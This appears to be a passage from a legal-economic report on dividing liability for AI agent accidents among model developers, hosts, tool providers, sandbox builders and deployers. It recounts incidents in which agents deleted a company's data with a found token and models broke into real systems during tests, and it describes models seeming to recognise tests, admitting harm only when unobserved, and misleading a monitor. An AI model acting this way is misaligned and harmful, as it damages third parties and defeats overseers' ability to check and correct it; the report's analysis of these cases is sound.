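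Adding a floor of 1.1 on the generalist produces the same final safety, and both firms earn more than they did with no floors. A promise alone couldn't have achieved this, because once the generalist had invested 1.1, the specialist would have done better by adding only 1 and stopping at 2.1. The law makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

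They prove that in every game of this form where both firms share the revenue, some weak floor lowers safety if it applies only to the specialist. But the game assumes that the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves out. A deployer can replace some training with backups and narrow permissions, but it can't easily teach a model to stop and ask. The game also leaves out harm to strangers. The result is therefore best read as a warning about rules that require only deployers to be careful, in cases where their precautions can replace the trainer's.

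A negligence standard for deployers might have a similar effect, because developers would know that most deployers would meet it. Strict liability for deployers is less prone to this problem, because a deployer that pays for all remaining harm still wants a safer model after it has met any standard. It does, however, have to be able to tell which models are safer.

### Strict liability or negligence for model makers

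A legislature that makes developers liable must still decide whether that includes developers who took care. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks it usually should. Deployers can't fully judge a complex and unpredictable system, so they can't reliably reward developers for making it safer. A cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car is even less able to do so. Herbosch would therefore make developers strictly liable, but reduce what they owe when the deployer was careless.

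Herbosch prefers a standard of care for deployers that rises with what they know. A developer that warns its customers clearly would then bear less of the loss when they ignore the warning, which gives it a reason to be frank. He presents this as an adjustment to existing tort law. Others have doubted that rules written for human decisions can work for autonomous machines, and he cites Ryan Calo's work on robots as one discussion of that problem.

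This resembles the compromise in which the expert pays unless they checked, but it could avoid one of that compromise's faults. Under a flexible standard, a court could stop requiring checks once a system was so reliable that they weren't worth their cost. A deployer that didn't check would then still meet the standard, so the developer would again bear the loss and would keep investing. Some excessive risk-taking would probably remain, because a deployer that met the standard wouldn't pay for the harm.

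Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule for the makers of general-purpose models. The central argument is that developers can't charge for all the benefits their models provide. Suppose a model's answers about medicine doses are worth $100 a year per user to society, the developer earns $20 of that, and the expected harm is $50. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 per user, so it would make the model refuse such questions even though the answers do more good than harm. Under negligence, a court could find answering reasonable, and the developer would keep its $20.

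Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil reply that the government should subsidise the outside benefits and keep strict liability for the harm. In the example, a subsidy of $80 per user would solve the problem. Ramakrishnan answers that a general grant would not solve it, because the developer could take the money and still refuse to answer. The subsidy would have to depend on particular functions in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine a government running such a scheme well.

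The argument is persuasive for information that many people use and few pay for, but weaker for most agents used for work. A business that pays for an agent to manage its servers gets most of the benefit, so the developer can recover more of the value through its price. Herbosch accepts that benefits to others matter, but would keep strict liability and deal with them through insurance schemes or subsidies.

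Another objection to making the developer pay is that others may misuse or change its model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model for diagnosis and harms a patient. Making the developer pay would discourage it from sharing the model, even with careful universities. A general-purpose model also has so many possible uses that its developer can hardly foresee them, and an insurer would struggle to price them. This is a good reason to charge the university for its own training mistakes, but it does not show that the developer should escape liability for faults it built into every copy.

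Weil's strongest argument for strict liability is about the decision to release a model. A negligence claim depends on showing which precaution the developer should have added. Weil, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, argues that this is impossible when harm comes from behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent", because there was no reasonable precaution to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In a 2014 Pennsylvania case, for example, the court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

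Ramakrishnan is probably right about models that nobody should have released. But most agents are worth using in some jobs and not in others, and courts rarely judge how many of them a business should run. The activity-level argument for strict liability still applies to these agents, so a narrower version of Weil's point holds.

The two rules may differ less in practice than the dispute suggests. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find a developer negligent from the model's behaviour alone if the model clearly malfunctioned or did something closely resembling a crime, so an agent that robbed a stranger would usually cost its developer money under either rule. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, so it would still get some benefit from precautions that go beyond avoiding a particular accident.

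A gap in negligence law matters more for agents than the choice between these rules. Courts generally recognise a duty to avoid causing physical injury, but they recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and under existing negligence law the customer may have no claim against anyone. The people at the rental counters, who lost time and perhaps money, could face the same difficulty. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. That duty would cover fraud, but it might not cover accidental damage to somebody's database.

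### Which layer the American proposals charge

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable was the best guarantee of safety. Legal experts doubted that existing law would hold creators liable. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

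Several proposals would change the law. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarises Durbin and Hawley's 2025 Senate bill, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue a developer for a defective design or a failure to warn, among other grounds. Stanciuc reports that by October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had put forward a narrower bill on hacking by AI models, and Representative Lori Trahan had released a draft of the CLAIM Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill limited to disasters.

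| Proposal | Form | Who would pay | When they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | When the system is defective, or for inadequate warnings or broken warranties |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Senators' proposal, 2026 | Developers | If they fail to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
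| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developers | When harm occurs, even if they took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Model for legislators, July 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | When a model causes catastrophic harm, however careful they were |

All four put most or all of the new liability on developers. Only the AI LEAD Act would clearly reach some deployers. A firm that fine-tunes an agent until it no longer acts cautiously might count as having substantially modified it, which makes sense because the firm has become a post-trainer. But a business that leaves a powerful access token where its agent can find it has neither modified the system nor intentionally misused it, so the bill would give that business no new reason to be careful, although other laws might.

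Hawley and Murphy's bill comes closest to a negligence rule, because its test is whether the developer's limits were reasonable. It suits cases such as the break-ins during security tests and the agent that allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system. It fits PocketOS less well, because that agent had found a valid token and needed no hacking skill to delete the volume.

Trahan's draft would apply strict liability much more broadly. It would give developers a reason to invest in safety measures that customers can't see, and to account for the harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. It would also produce the problems that De Chiara and colleagues and Ramakrishnan describe, unless something else kept deployers careful and stopped developers from withdrawing useful functions. A defence based on the deployer's carelessness, like the one Herbosch proposes, would solve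 some of these problems.

The Future of Life Institute sets a very high threshold for a disaster, which must kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy $1 billion of property, either in one event or over twelve months. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The earlier example of 10,000 deployments, with $20 million of expected losses a year, reaches a fiftieth of the financial threshold. The bill would do little about everyday accidents, but it avoids much of Ramakrishnan's worry about ordinary useful functions.

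The institute exempts deployers, infrastructure providers and tool providers from this liability, while leaving negligence and other existing claims in place. It argues that smaller firms can't test or repair the underlying model. That is fair for a fault inside the model, but less convincing when a tool provider could have prevented the disaster with an ordinary security check. For models with published weights, the developer would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. A developer that can't withdraw its model would have to consider later uses before publishing it.

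None of the four proposals appears to give tool providers or sandbox builders a new reason to act, even though Railway's delay and a test of Irregular's network connection were among the cheapest precautions in the 2026 cases. A liable developer could press others to take such precautions, for example by insisting that its testing partners prove their sandboxes are closed, as Anthropic now does. The developer has less influence over a company like Railway, because its model may reach Railway through a command typed into a customer's terminal, without any agreement between the two firms.

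## Dividing liability between layers

A liable developer can pressure only the firms it deals with, but a court or legislature could pressure firms at every layer directly by dividing the loss among them. Each firm's level of care then depends on how the law sets its share.

### Why a fixed share weakens the incentive

The firm in the earlier example has an agent that could cause a $200,000 accident. A narrow token costs the firm $1,000 a year and prevents $12,000 of expected harm, and a confirmation step costs another $3,000 and prevents another $6,000. If the law makes the firm pay 30 per cent of any loss, however careful it was, the firm spends on precautions as if the accident would destroy only $60,000. It still buys the token, which saves it $3,600, but skips the confirmation step, which would save it only $1,800. The total cost to society is then $9,000 instead of $6,000.

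A firm that pays a share *s* of the loss minimises *x* + *s* *p*(*x*)*h*, and stops spending where −*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1/*s*. At 30 per cent, it stops while another dollar of precaution would still prevent $3.33 of harm. Raising its share would make it spend more on precaution, but if the shares add up to 100 per cent, another firm's share would fall. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa point out that the total can exceed 100 per cent only if the firms pay more than the victims receive, which amounts to adding a fine.

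A firm that bears only part of the liability sometimes still has enough incentive to take a precaution. In the example with 10,000 deployments, the cheapest plan was for the tool provider to delay deletions and the sandbox builder to close off the agent's environment. With the sandbox in place, the delay costs $0.5 million and prevents $4.8 million of harm, so the tool provider will add it if its share of liability is above about 10 per cent. With the delay in place, the sandbox costs $1 million and prevents $2.8 million of harm, so its builder needs a share of about 36 per cent. Both firms would therefore act if they split liability evenly. If all six layers split it evenly, at about 17 per cent each, only the tool provider would act, and the total cost would rise from $2.7 million to $4.5 million.

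### A standard of care for each layer

Negligence can restore the incentive because each firm's liability depends on its own conduct. Suppose a court requires the tool provider to delay deletions and the sandbox builder to close the environment, and requires nothing of the other layers. If both comply, neither owes anything. If only the tool provider drops its precaution, it saves $0.5 million, but expected harm rises from $1.2 million to $6 million, and it owes the full $6 million as the only careless firm. The sandbox builder would likewise save $1 million and owe $4 million. Both firms therefore comply, so it doesn't matter how the court would split a loss between two careless firms.

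This works less well if a firm expects another layer to be careless, perhaps because that layer has no money to lose. Suppose the firm with the $200,000 accident skips the confirmation step, and the court assigns 30 per cent of the fault to it and 70 per cent to a careless partner. The firm then pays $1,000 for the token and $2,400 in expected damages, a total of $3,400. Meeting the standard would cost $4,000, so the firm would rather be negligent.

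The court also needs a lot of information. In the example, it must know the cost and remaining harm for all sixteen combinations of precautions, and how often the safeguards fail together.

The court must also judge the layers together. If it looked only at the post-trainer, it would require the training, even though the training is not worth its cost once the delay and the sandbox are in place. The court would also have to revise its standards as the market grew.

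### When firms do not know each other's costs

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that charging whichever firm could have prevented an accident most cheaply can fail when the firms are strangers. Each firm has to decide what to do before an accident, when no one has compared their costs.

A game with invented numbers shows why. An accident would cost 100, and either of two firms, A and B, can prevent it alone. Prevention costs each firm either 20 or 60, with equal probability, and each firm knows only its own cost. After an accident, a court learns both prevention costs and makes the firm with the lower one pay the full 100, or makes each firm pay half if they are equal.

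A firm with a cost of 60 does nothing, because it would owe at most 50. If the other firm's cost is 20, the other firm owes all the damages, and if both firms' costs are 60, each owes 50. A firm with a cost of 20 can work this out. If it does nothing, there is a 50 per cent chance that the other firm has a cost of 60 and also does nothing, in which case the firm with the lower cost owes the full 100. Its expected bill is at least 50, so it spends the 20.

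| The firms' costs | Chance | Best outcome | Court charges the cheaper firm | Law names firm A in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20 | 25% | 20 | 40 (both act) | 20 |
| One 20, one 60 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 40 on average |
| Both 60 | 25% | 60 | 100 (nobody acts) | 60 |
| Expected cost | | 30 | 45 | 40 |

Charging the cheaper firm therefore costs 45 on average, compared with a minimum of 30. Duplicated precautions account for 5 of the extra 15, and accidents that nobody prevents account for the other 10.

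The firms could reach 30 only if each knew the other's cost. Without that knowledge, the lowest possible figure is 40, which they reach when one firm always acts and the other never does. A law could achieve this by announcing that firm A will pay for every accident, because firm A would then act even at a cost of 60, which is less than the damages. In this game, a somewhat arbitrary rule that everyone can predict is better than an accurate search for the cheapest avoider after the event. If the higher cost were 90 instead of 60, the search would be better, because naming firm A would cost 55 on average, while charging the cheaper firm would still cost 45.

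Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the underlying problem a "tragedy of common safety", because one firm pays for a precaution that spares both firms from liability. If the higher cost were 40 instead, and firm B acted only when its cost was 20, firm A could spend 40 to prevent 50 of expected harm. But firm A would expect to owe only 25 if it did nothing, so it would not take the precaution.

Their general formula exaggerates the problem. It multiplies the chance that the other party takes no care by the chance that the other party has the higher cost, as if these were unrelated, even though parties fail to take care because their costs are high. In their example, each party's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero up to the full harm. The formula implies that parties take care only when it costs less than 38 per cent of the harm. Calculating the two chances together raises this threshold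 to 50 per cent, the best any rule can achieve without shared knowledge. Charging the cheaper party therefore doesn't always fail between strangers, but it does when deciding in advance who should act would have been better, as in the game with costs of 20 and 60.

How often this happens in an agent stack depends on what the firms can find out about each other's costs. Anthropic and Irregular could have asked each other. Firms that have never dealt with each other can still make some good guesses. For example, a tool provider that already delays some deletions can surely extend the delay for less than a developer would spend on retraining. They would find it much harder to guess whether the host or the maker of the agent product could screen commands more cheaply.

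### Fines and reimbursement

A regulator could fine a firm for lacking a precaution whether or not an accident happens, so another firm's care would not protect it from the fine. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that well-chosen fines reach the lowest possible cost without shared knowledge. In the game, that means fining firm A more than 60 if it does nothing and never fining firm B, for an expected cost of 40. Fining both firms equally does worse. A fine between 20 and 60 gives an expected cost of 45 again, and a higher one makes both firms act every time, at an average cost of 80.

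To set such fines, the regulator has to know the range of costs that firms face, though not each firm's cost. It also has to be able to check whether a firm has taken a precaution. An inspector could test a cloud company's deletion delay by deleting an empty volume, but would find it much harder to tell how carefully a developer had trained its model. The fines work as intended only if firms don't also pay damages, so victims would need insurance. The analysis also assumes an ideal regulator, one that the industry has not captured.

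The other remedy is to make firms liable for each other's precautions as well as for harm. The firm that could prevent an accident at lower cost pays for the accident if it happens, or repays the other firm's costs if that firm prevented it. Suppose firm A always takes precautions and firm B never does. If precautions cost A 60 and would have cost B 20, B repays A the 60. If firms with equal costs split the bill, neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour, and the expected cost is 40. The same is true if B always takes precautions and A never does, so the firms still need a way to settle which of them will act.

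Reimbursement would also require courts to hear cases in which no harm had occurred. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa ask how a court could verify that a motorist who slowed down before a crossing had prevented an accident. They think the rule is more practical for rescues and some industrial accidents. Delayed deletion might also be suitable, because the tool provider has a record of each time a customer cancels an agent's mistaken deletion. The provider could count the losses it had prevented and claim reimbursement. A developer who trained the agent to stop and ask would usually have no record of the losses this prevented.

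### When one firm acts last

Agent accidents usually develop in stages, with the model's training coming long before the final command. Under the doctrine of *last clear chance*, the party that had the last opportunity to avoid an accident bears the whole loss. The doctrine dates to an 1842 English case about a donkey left in a road.

Suppose firm A in the game decides first, and firm B sees what it did. Under last clear chance, firm B pays for any accident, so it always steps in if firm A has done nothing. Firm A knows this and never acts. There are no accidents, but the average cost is 40. The average would fall to 30 if firm A acted when its own cost was 20 and left the job to firm B when its own cost was 60.

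Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa would do this by making firm A repay whatever firm B spends to make up for firm A's inaction. Firm A would then compare its own cost with firm B's average of 40. An ordinary negligence rule doesn't solve the problem, because a duty on firm B to step in lets firm A rely on firm B. Laufer and colleagues similarly found that a safety floor for the specialist can lead the generalist to contribute nothing.

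Railway had the last opportunity to stop the deletion at PocketOS and could have done so cheaply, so the last clear chance doctrine would have sensibly placed the loss on Railway. As a general rule for agents, though, the doctrine would weaken developers' incentive to train models well and make tool providers liable for harms they are poorly placed to stop.

The analysis also assumes that the later firm can see what the earlier one did. Railway cannot see how carefully a developer trained the model behind a request, so it is much as if the two firms decided at the same time. But a developer that hires a sandbox builder can check the builder's work by testing the network connection before the agent starts.

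### When nobody was careless

Even if every layer meets its standard, some harm remains. In the example with 10,000 deployments, it was $1.2 million a year. Economists call responsibility for this harm *residual liability*. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) examines rules that split it between injurer and victim, whereas negligence and strict liability leave all of it with one of them. The jurists Grotius and Pufendorf favoured splitting it as early as the seventeenth century.

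Carbonara and colleagues explain that sharing liability need not weaken the incentive to take care, provided that only careful parties get to share. Economists had long assumed that any sharing would weaken it. Suppose the firm with the $200,000 accident takes both precautions for $4,000 and bears 60 per cent of the remaining $2,000 of expected harm, for a total cost of $5,200. Dropping the confirmation step would still make the firm negligent and cost it $9,000, so it takes full care.

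Sharing liability does change how many agents the firm runs. Under negligence, the firm ran a third agent that was worth $5,000 a year but cost society $6,000. Under sharing, that agent would cost the firm $5,200, so the firm would give it up. The victims still bear the other $800 of expected harm, which gives them some reason to limit their own exposure. In this example, the firm runs the right number of agents whenever it bears more than half of the expected harm.

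Carbonara and colleagues find that sharing the loss is most attractive when the two sides are similar in how well they can reduce the risk, or when the aims of the law conflict. Sharing also works as mutual insurance for people who dislike large losses. Their model has one injurer and one victim, so it doesn't settle how several firms should share the loss. They also note that without fault, it can be hard to say who counts as an injurer, which is a serious problem when six layers contributed to the same accident. One reasonable approach is to put most of the residual loss on the deployer, which decides how many agents to run, or on a firm that can pass the cost to the deployer through its price.

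### Joint liability in Europe, relative fault in Colorado

Suppose two firms cause a $100,000 loss, and a court finds one 20 per cent at fault and the other 80 per cent. Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, the victim collects $20,000 from the first firm and $80,000 from the second. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $100,000 from either firm, which can then try to recover the other's share. If both firms can pay and the claim between them succeeds, each firm pays the same amount under either rule and so has the same incentive to prevent the loss.

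The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) uses joint and several liability. It revises product liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. So is the maker of a defective component that made the product defective, if the product's maker built the component in or agreed to its connection.

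If a defect in its model causes a personal agent to delete a family's photographs, the family could claim the full loss from either the agent's maker or the model's maker. The model's maker would not be liable if the defect came from the agent's design or from the agent maker's instructions. If another company's carelessness also contributed, the two makers would still be liable for the full loss. A court could reduce the award if the family's own carelessness contributed.

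A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as a maker. This would probably include some firms that fine-tune models. A cloud service that an agent found on its own would probably not count as a component, since the agent's maker never agreed to the connection. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

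The directive secures the family's claim but leaves the final division between the firms to national law, so it doesn't determine how strong each firm's incentive to take care is. National courts would weaken that incentive if they divided losses in fixed proportions, but could restore it by charging the losses to the firm that fell short.

The European Union also allows a defence that weakens the strict rule for agents. A maker can avoid liability by proving that the state of science at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can remove this defence under certain conditions. An agent's unpredictable behaviour might qualify for the defence, and Weil thinks negligence fails in the same situation.

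The directive also covers only individuals, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes. PocketOS could not have claimed under these rules because it is a company and the data was commercial. The people at the rental counters lost time, but the directive covers that only if it results from one of the listed kinds of damage.

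The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This rule applies to discrimination claims about automated decisions made from 1 January 2027 on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The law creates no new joint and several liability, though it preserves any that existing law allows. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to.

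This gives developers a reason to be precise about what their systems are for. They must also tell deployers about known risks and limitations, which should help deployers take precautions. But a developer could describe its intended uses narrowly while expecting customers to go beyond them. Courts would have to decide whether the developer had encouraged the wider use through its marketing or contracts.

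Relative fault gives a firm a good incentive only if its share of liability falls when it takes more care. If courts tended to assign developers 30 per cent however much care they took, the rule would work like a fixed share. Colorado has also made fault harder to measure. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the state's original AI act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and that the new law drops it. Courts will have to judge fault by existing discrimination law and the new disclosure duties.

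### How mock jurors divide the fault

In the United States, juries often decide how much fault each party bears. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and trained them in a simplified legal test of fault. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, each causing a $100,000 loss.

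One of the four resembles PocketOS. A restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server he shares with a neighbour's electronics shop, and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old data without asking, most of it the neighbour's. The neighbour manages the server and has ignored two emails recommending backups.

The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault between the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it and the AI system itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. In the last phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

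In the first phase, 69 (36 per cent) of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases blamed the AI system at least once. The AI system received some blame in 37 per cent of answers about the deleted data, but in 10 per cent of answers about a weight-loss plan that included a proper warning.

When participants could no longer blame the AI system, they often shifted some of its share of the blame to someone other than the company behind it. In 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent), they gave at least some of it to the victim or the user. This count is generous because it includes participants who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The victim or the user received more than that scaling would give them in only 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

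One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Adding the AI system's share to the company's would have brought the company to 55 per cent. The participant instead cut the company's share to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. Under proportionate liability, the company would then pay $30,000 of a $100,000 loss instead of $55,000. If companies came to expect verdicts like this, they would have less reason to prevent accidents.

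Most participants did not adjust their findings to change who got paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested four rules under which a small change in fault causes a large change in payment, such as one that denies any compensation to a victim who is at least 50 per cent at fault. No rule had a statistically significant effect by itself, but when pooled, the four raised the share of findings on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned where it was, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to recover compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

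These participants worked alone from short written summaries, while real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each other. The experiment also treated the AI's developer and deployer as one company, on the assumption that such firms can settle their shares of liability by contract. Its results therefore don't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer, a host and a cloud company.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for firms and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. If jurors shifted blame from a company to a user with little money, the victim could still collect from the company, as long as the jury found it at least partly at fault. This rule would not help when the blame shifted only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers, because courts subtract the victim's share of the fault from the damages.

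## What firms, victims and courts cannot see

Even under joint and several liability, a victim must first show that a firm was careless or sold a defective product, and that this caused the loss. In most agent accidents, the evidence is on the computers of the firms the victim would sue.

Three gaps can defeat the claim. A *hidden action* is a choice that others cannot observe, such as how carefully a developer checks its training tasks. A *hidden fact* is something a firm doesn't know but would need to know to take the right precautions, such as a model's tendency to persist when it should stop, or the value of the data in a customer's database. An accident has an *unprovable cause* when nobody can show which firm's choice led to it, even if everyone agrees on what each firm did.

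A court's inability to see what precautions a firm took mainly makes negligence less effective, because strict liability doesn't require the court to judge those precautions. Even under strict liability, though, a firm can't choose its precautions well if it doesn't know the danger. Both rules are less effective when nobody can prove what caused the harm, because firms then avoid paying for some of the harm they do.

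The lost incentive can be large. Suppose the firm with the $200,000 accident is strictly liable, but victims can prove the cause only some of the time. Its confirmation step costs $3,000 and prevents $6,000 of expected harm, so the firm buys it only if victims succeed in more than half of cases. It buys the narrow token if they succeed in more than about 8 per cent. A court could restore the full incentive by raising damages. If one victim in four succeeds, it would have to charge $800,000 for each proven $200,000 loss. But the court would need to know the success rate, and many firms couldn't pay.

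### What each layer knows

| Layer | What it knows | What it cannot know | Who could verify its precautions | How this defeats liability placed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrainer | The training text and what it filtered out | What later firms will add to the model or connect it to | An evaluator with access to the training data | Victims can rarely trace an accident back to the training text |
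| Post-trainer | Its training tasks and test results | How the model acts in situations nobody tested | An evaluator with access to the model and training records, but only in part | A court can't easily tell careful training from careless training |
| Host | Requests, outputs and what its screens blocked | Whether a command affects live data | An auditor with the logs | Victims may not know which host was involved |
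| Tool provider | The request, the account and the powers of each token | The task behind the request | Any customer, by running a test | The request looks authorised, so the loss looks like the customer's fault |
| Sandbox builder | The connections it built | Flaws that a stronger model will find | The developer that hired it, by testing the sandbox | Outsiders don't know the sandbox exists |
| Deployer | The task, the permissions and the value of the data | The model's hidden tendencies | A court, from the deployer's settings and logs | It pays, but can't tell which model would have been safer |

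A negligence rule is more workable for tool providers and sandbox builders, whose precautions others can test directly, than for post-trainers.

Firms could tell each other what they know about risks, but Reed and colleagues think they often keep it confidential for commercial reasons. In other cases, a firm doesn't know that it has created a risk. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that American law can hold a principal liable for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly. That gives users a reason to check what they can see, but little reason to look for tendencies that would take 30,000 trials to rule out.

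A firm can also be unaware of problems in its own layer. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misbehaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

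### What it took Anthropic to find its own incidents

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had found three break-ins by the next day. To move quickly, it had an AI agent search the 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records to share with METR, the evaluation group. They contained the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

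Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

People could not have read all 9.2 million records. At half an hour each, that would take 4.6 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,300 people. If an AI review costs ten cents a record, the total would be $920,000. The search found all four known incidents, but it is not conclusive, because Claude was reviewing other Claude models' work, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already led one of Anthropic's monitors to treat real systems as simulated.

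The victims had much less information. Even a victim that noticed an intrusion might never have connected it to a test at an AI company. Without Anthropic's search, no liability rule would have made anyone pay for these break-ins.

### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developer intends). It based this judgement largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the systems they attacked as simulated.

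By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based only on what they wrote. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than the model had been during the attack. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it sounded.

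The July account attributes most of the fault to the sandbox, which Irregular built, while the September account shifts some of it to the model, which Anthropic alone trained. Irregular could still be at fault, but a court dividing liability would have reason to give Anthropic a larger share. If the two firms had settled in August, they would have divided the loss using an explanation that the better-informed firm abandoned within weeks.

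Anthropic's revised view is more believable because it goes against the company's interest, but the earlier view had already spread. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin says Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that claim. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

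Even the longer investigation found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. A victim who had to identify the careless training decision would therefore need to prove something that Anthropic could not establish even with all its own records.

Anthropic and AISI similarly disagree about why newer models behaved better when they repeated an AISI test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been better trained, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. If training made the difference, a victim could argue that Anthropic should have done more of it sooner. But if the models only noticed the test, the results are poor evidence that any such precaution existed.

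### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

Computer scientists study a narrower version of the problem, in which they try to identify which agent caused a team of agents to fail at a task, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, built from 184 failures by 127 teams of agents.

They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, let τ be the original run, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects what agent *i* did at step *t*. The error is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0. This is close to the "but for" test in law, under which a defendant's act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

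When several errors pass the test, the benchmark attributes the failure to the earliest. This is a convention, and the legal doctrine of last clear chance does the opposite by placing responsibility on whoever had the last opportunity to prevent the harm. At PocketOS, the earliest decisive error might be storing the token, but Railway had the last chance to prevent the loss.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Sometimes they had to visit the websites an agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. A court would face the same question in deciding whether a tool provider or a trainer was responsible.

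Language models did worse. At best, they named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. For a well-developed, hand-designed team of agents, no method found the right step more than 8.8 per cent of the time.

Models from 2026 have done only somewhat better. *ReCast* (2026) asked three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to go through each record step by step. They picked the right step in 11 to 32 per cent of cases across Who&When and another benchmark, TraceElephant. These rates are not an upper limit, because none of the three was among the strongest models by late 2026 and specialised methods may do better. But a civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a tool that is right at most about a third of the time can't meet that standard alone.

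Real cases may also be harder than these tests. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects 1,140 failures with records about seven times as long, on average, as those in Who&When. The step where an error began is often hard to tell apart from later steps that passed it on, according to *SIRCA* (2026). Some failures have no single right answer, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that one newer benchmark accepts several for some of them. Investigators also often lack a correct result to compare against, because outside a benchmark nobody may know what it would have been (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

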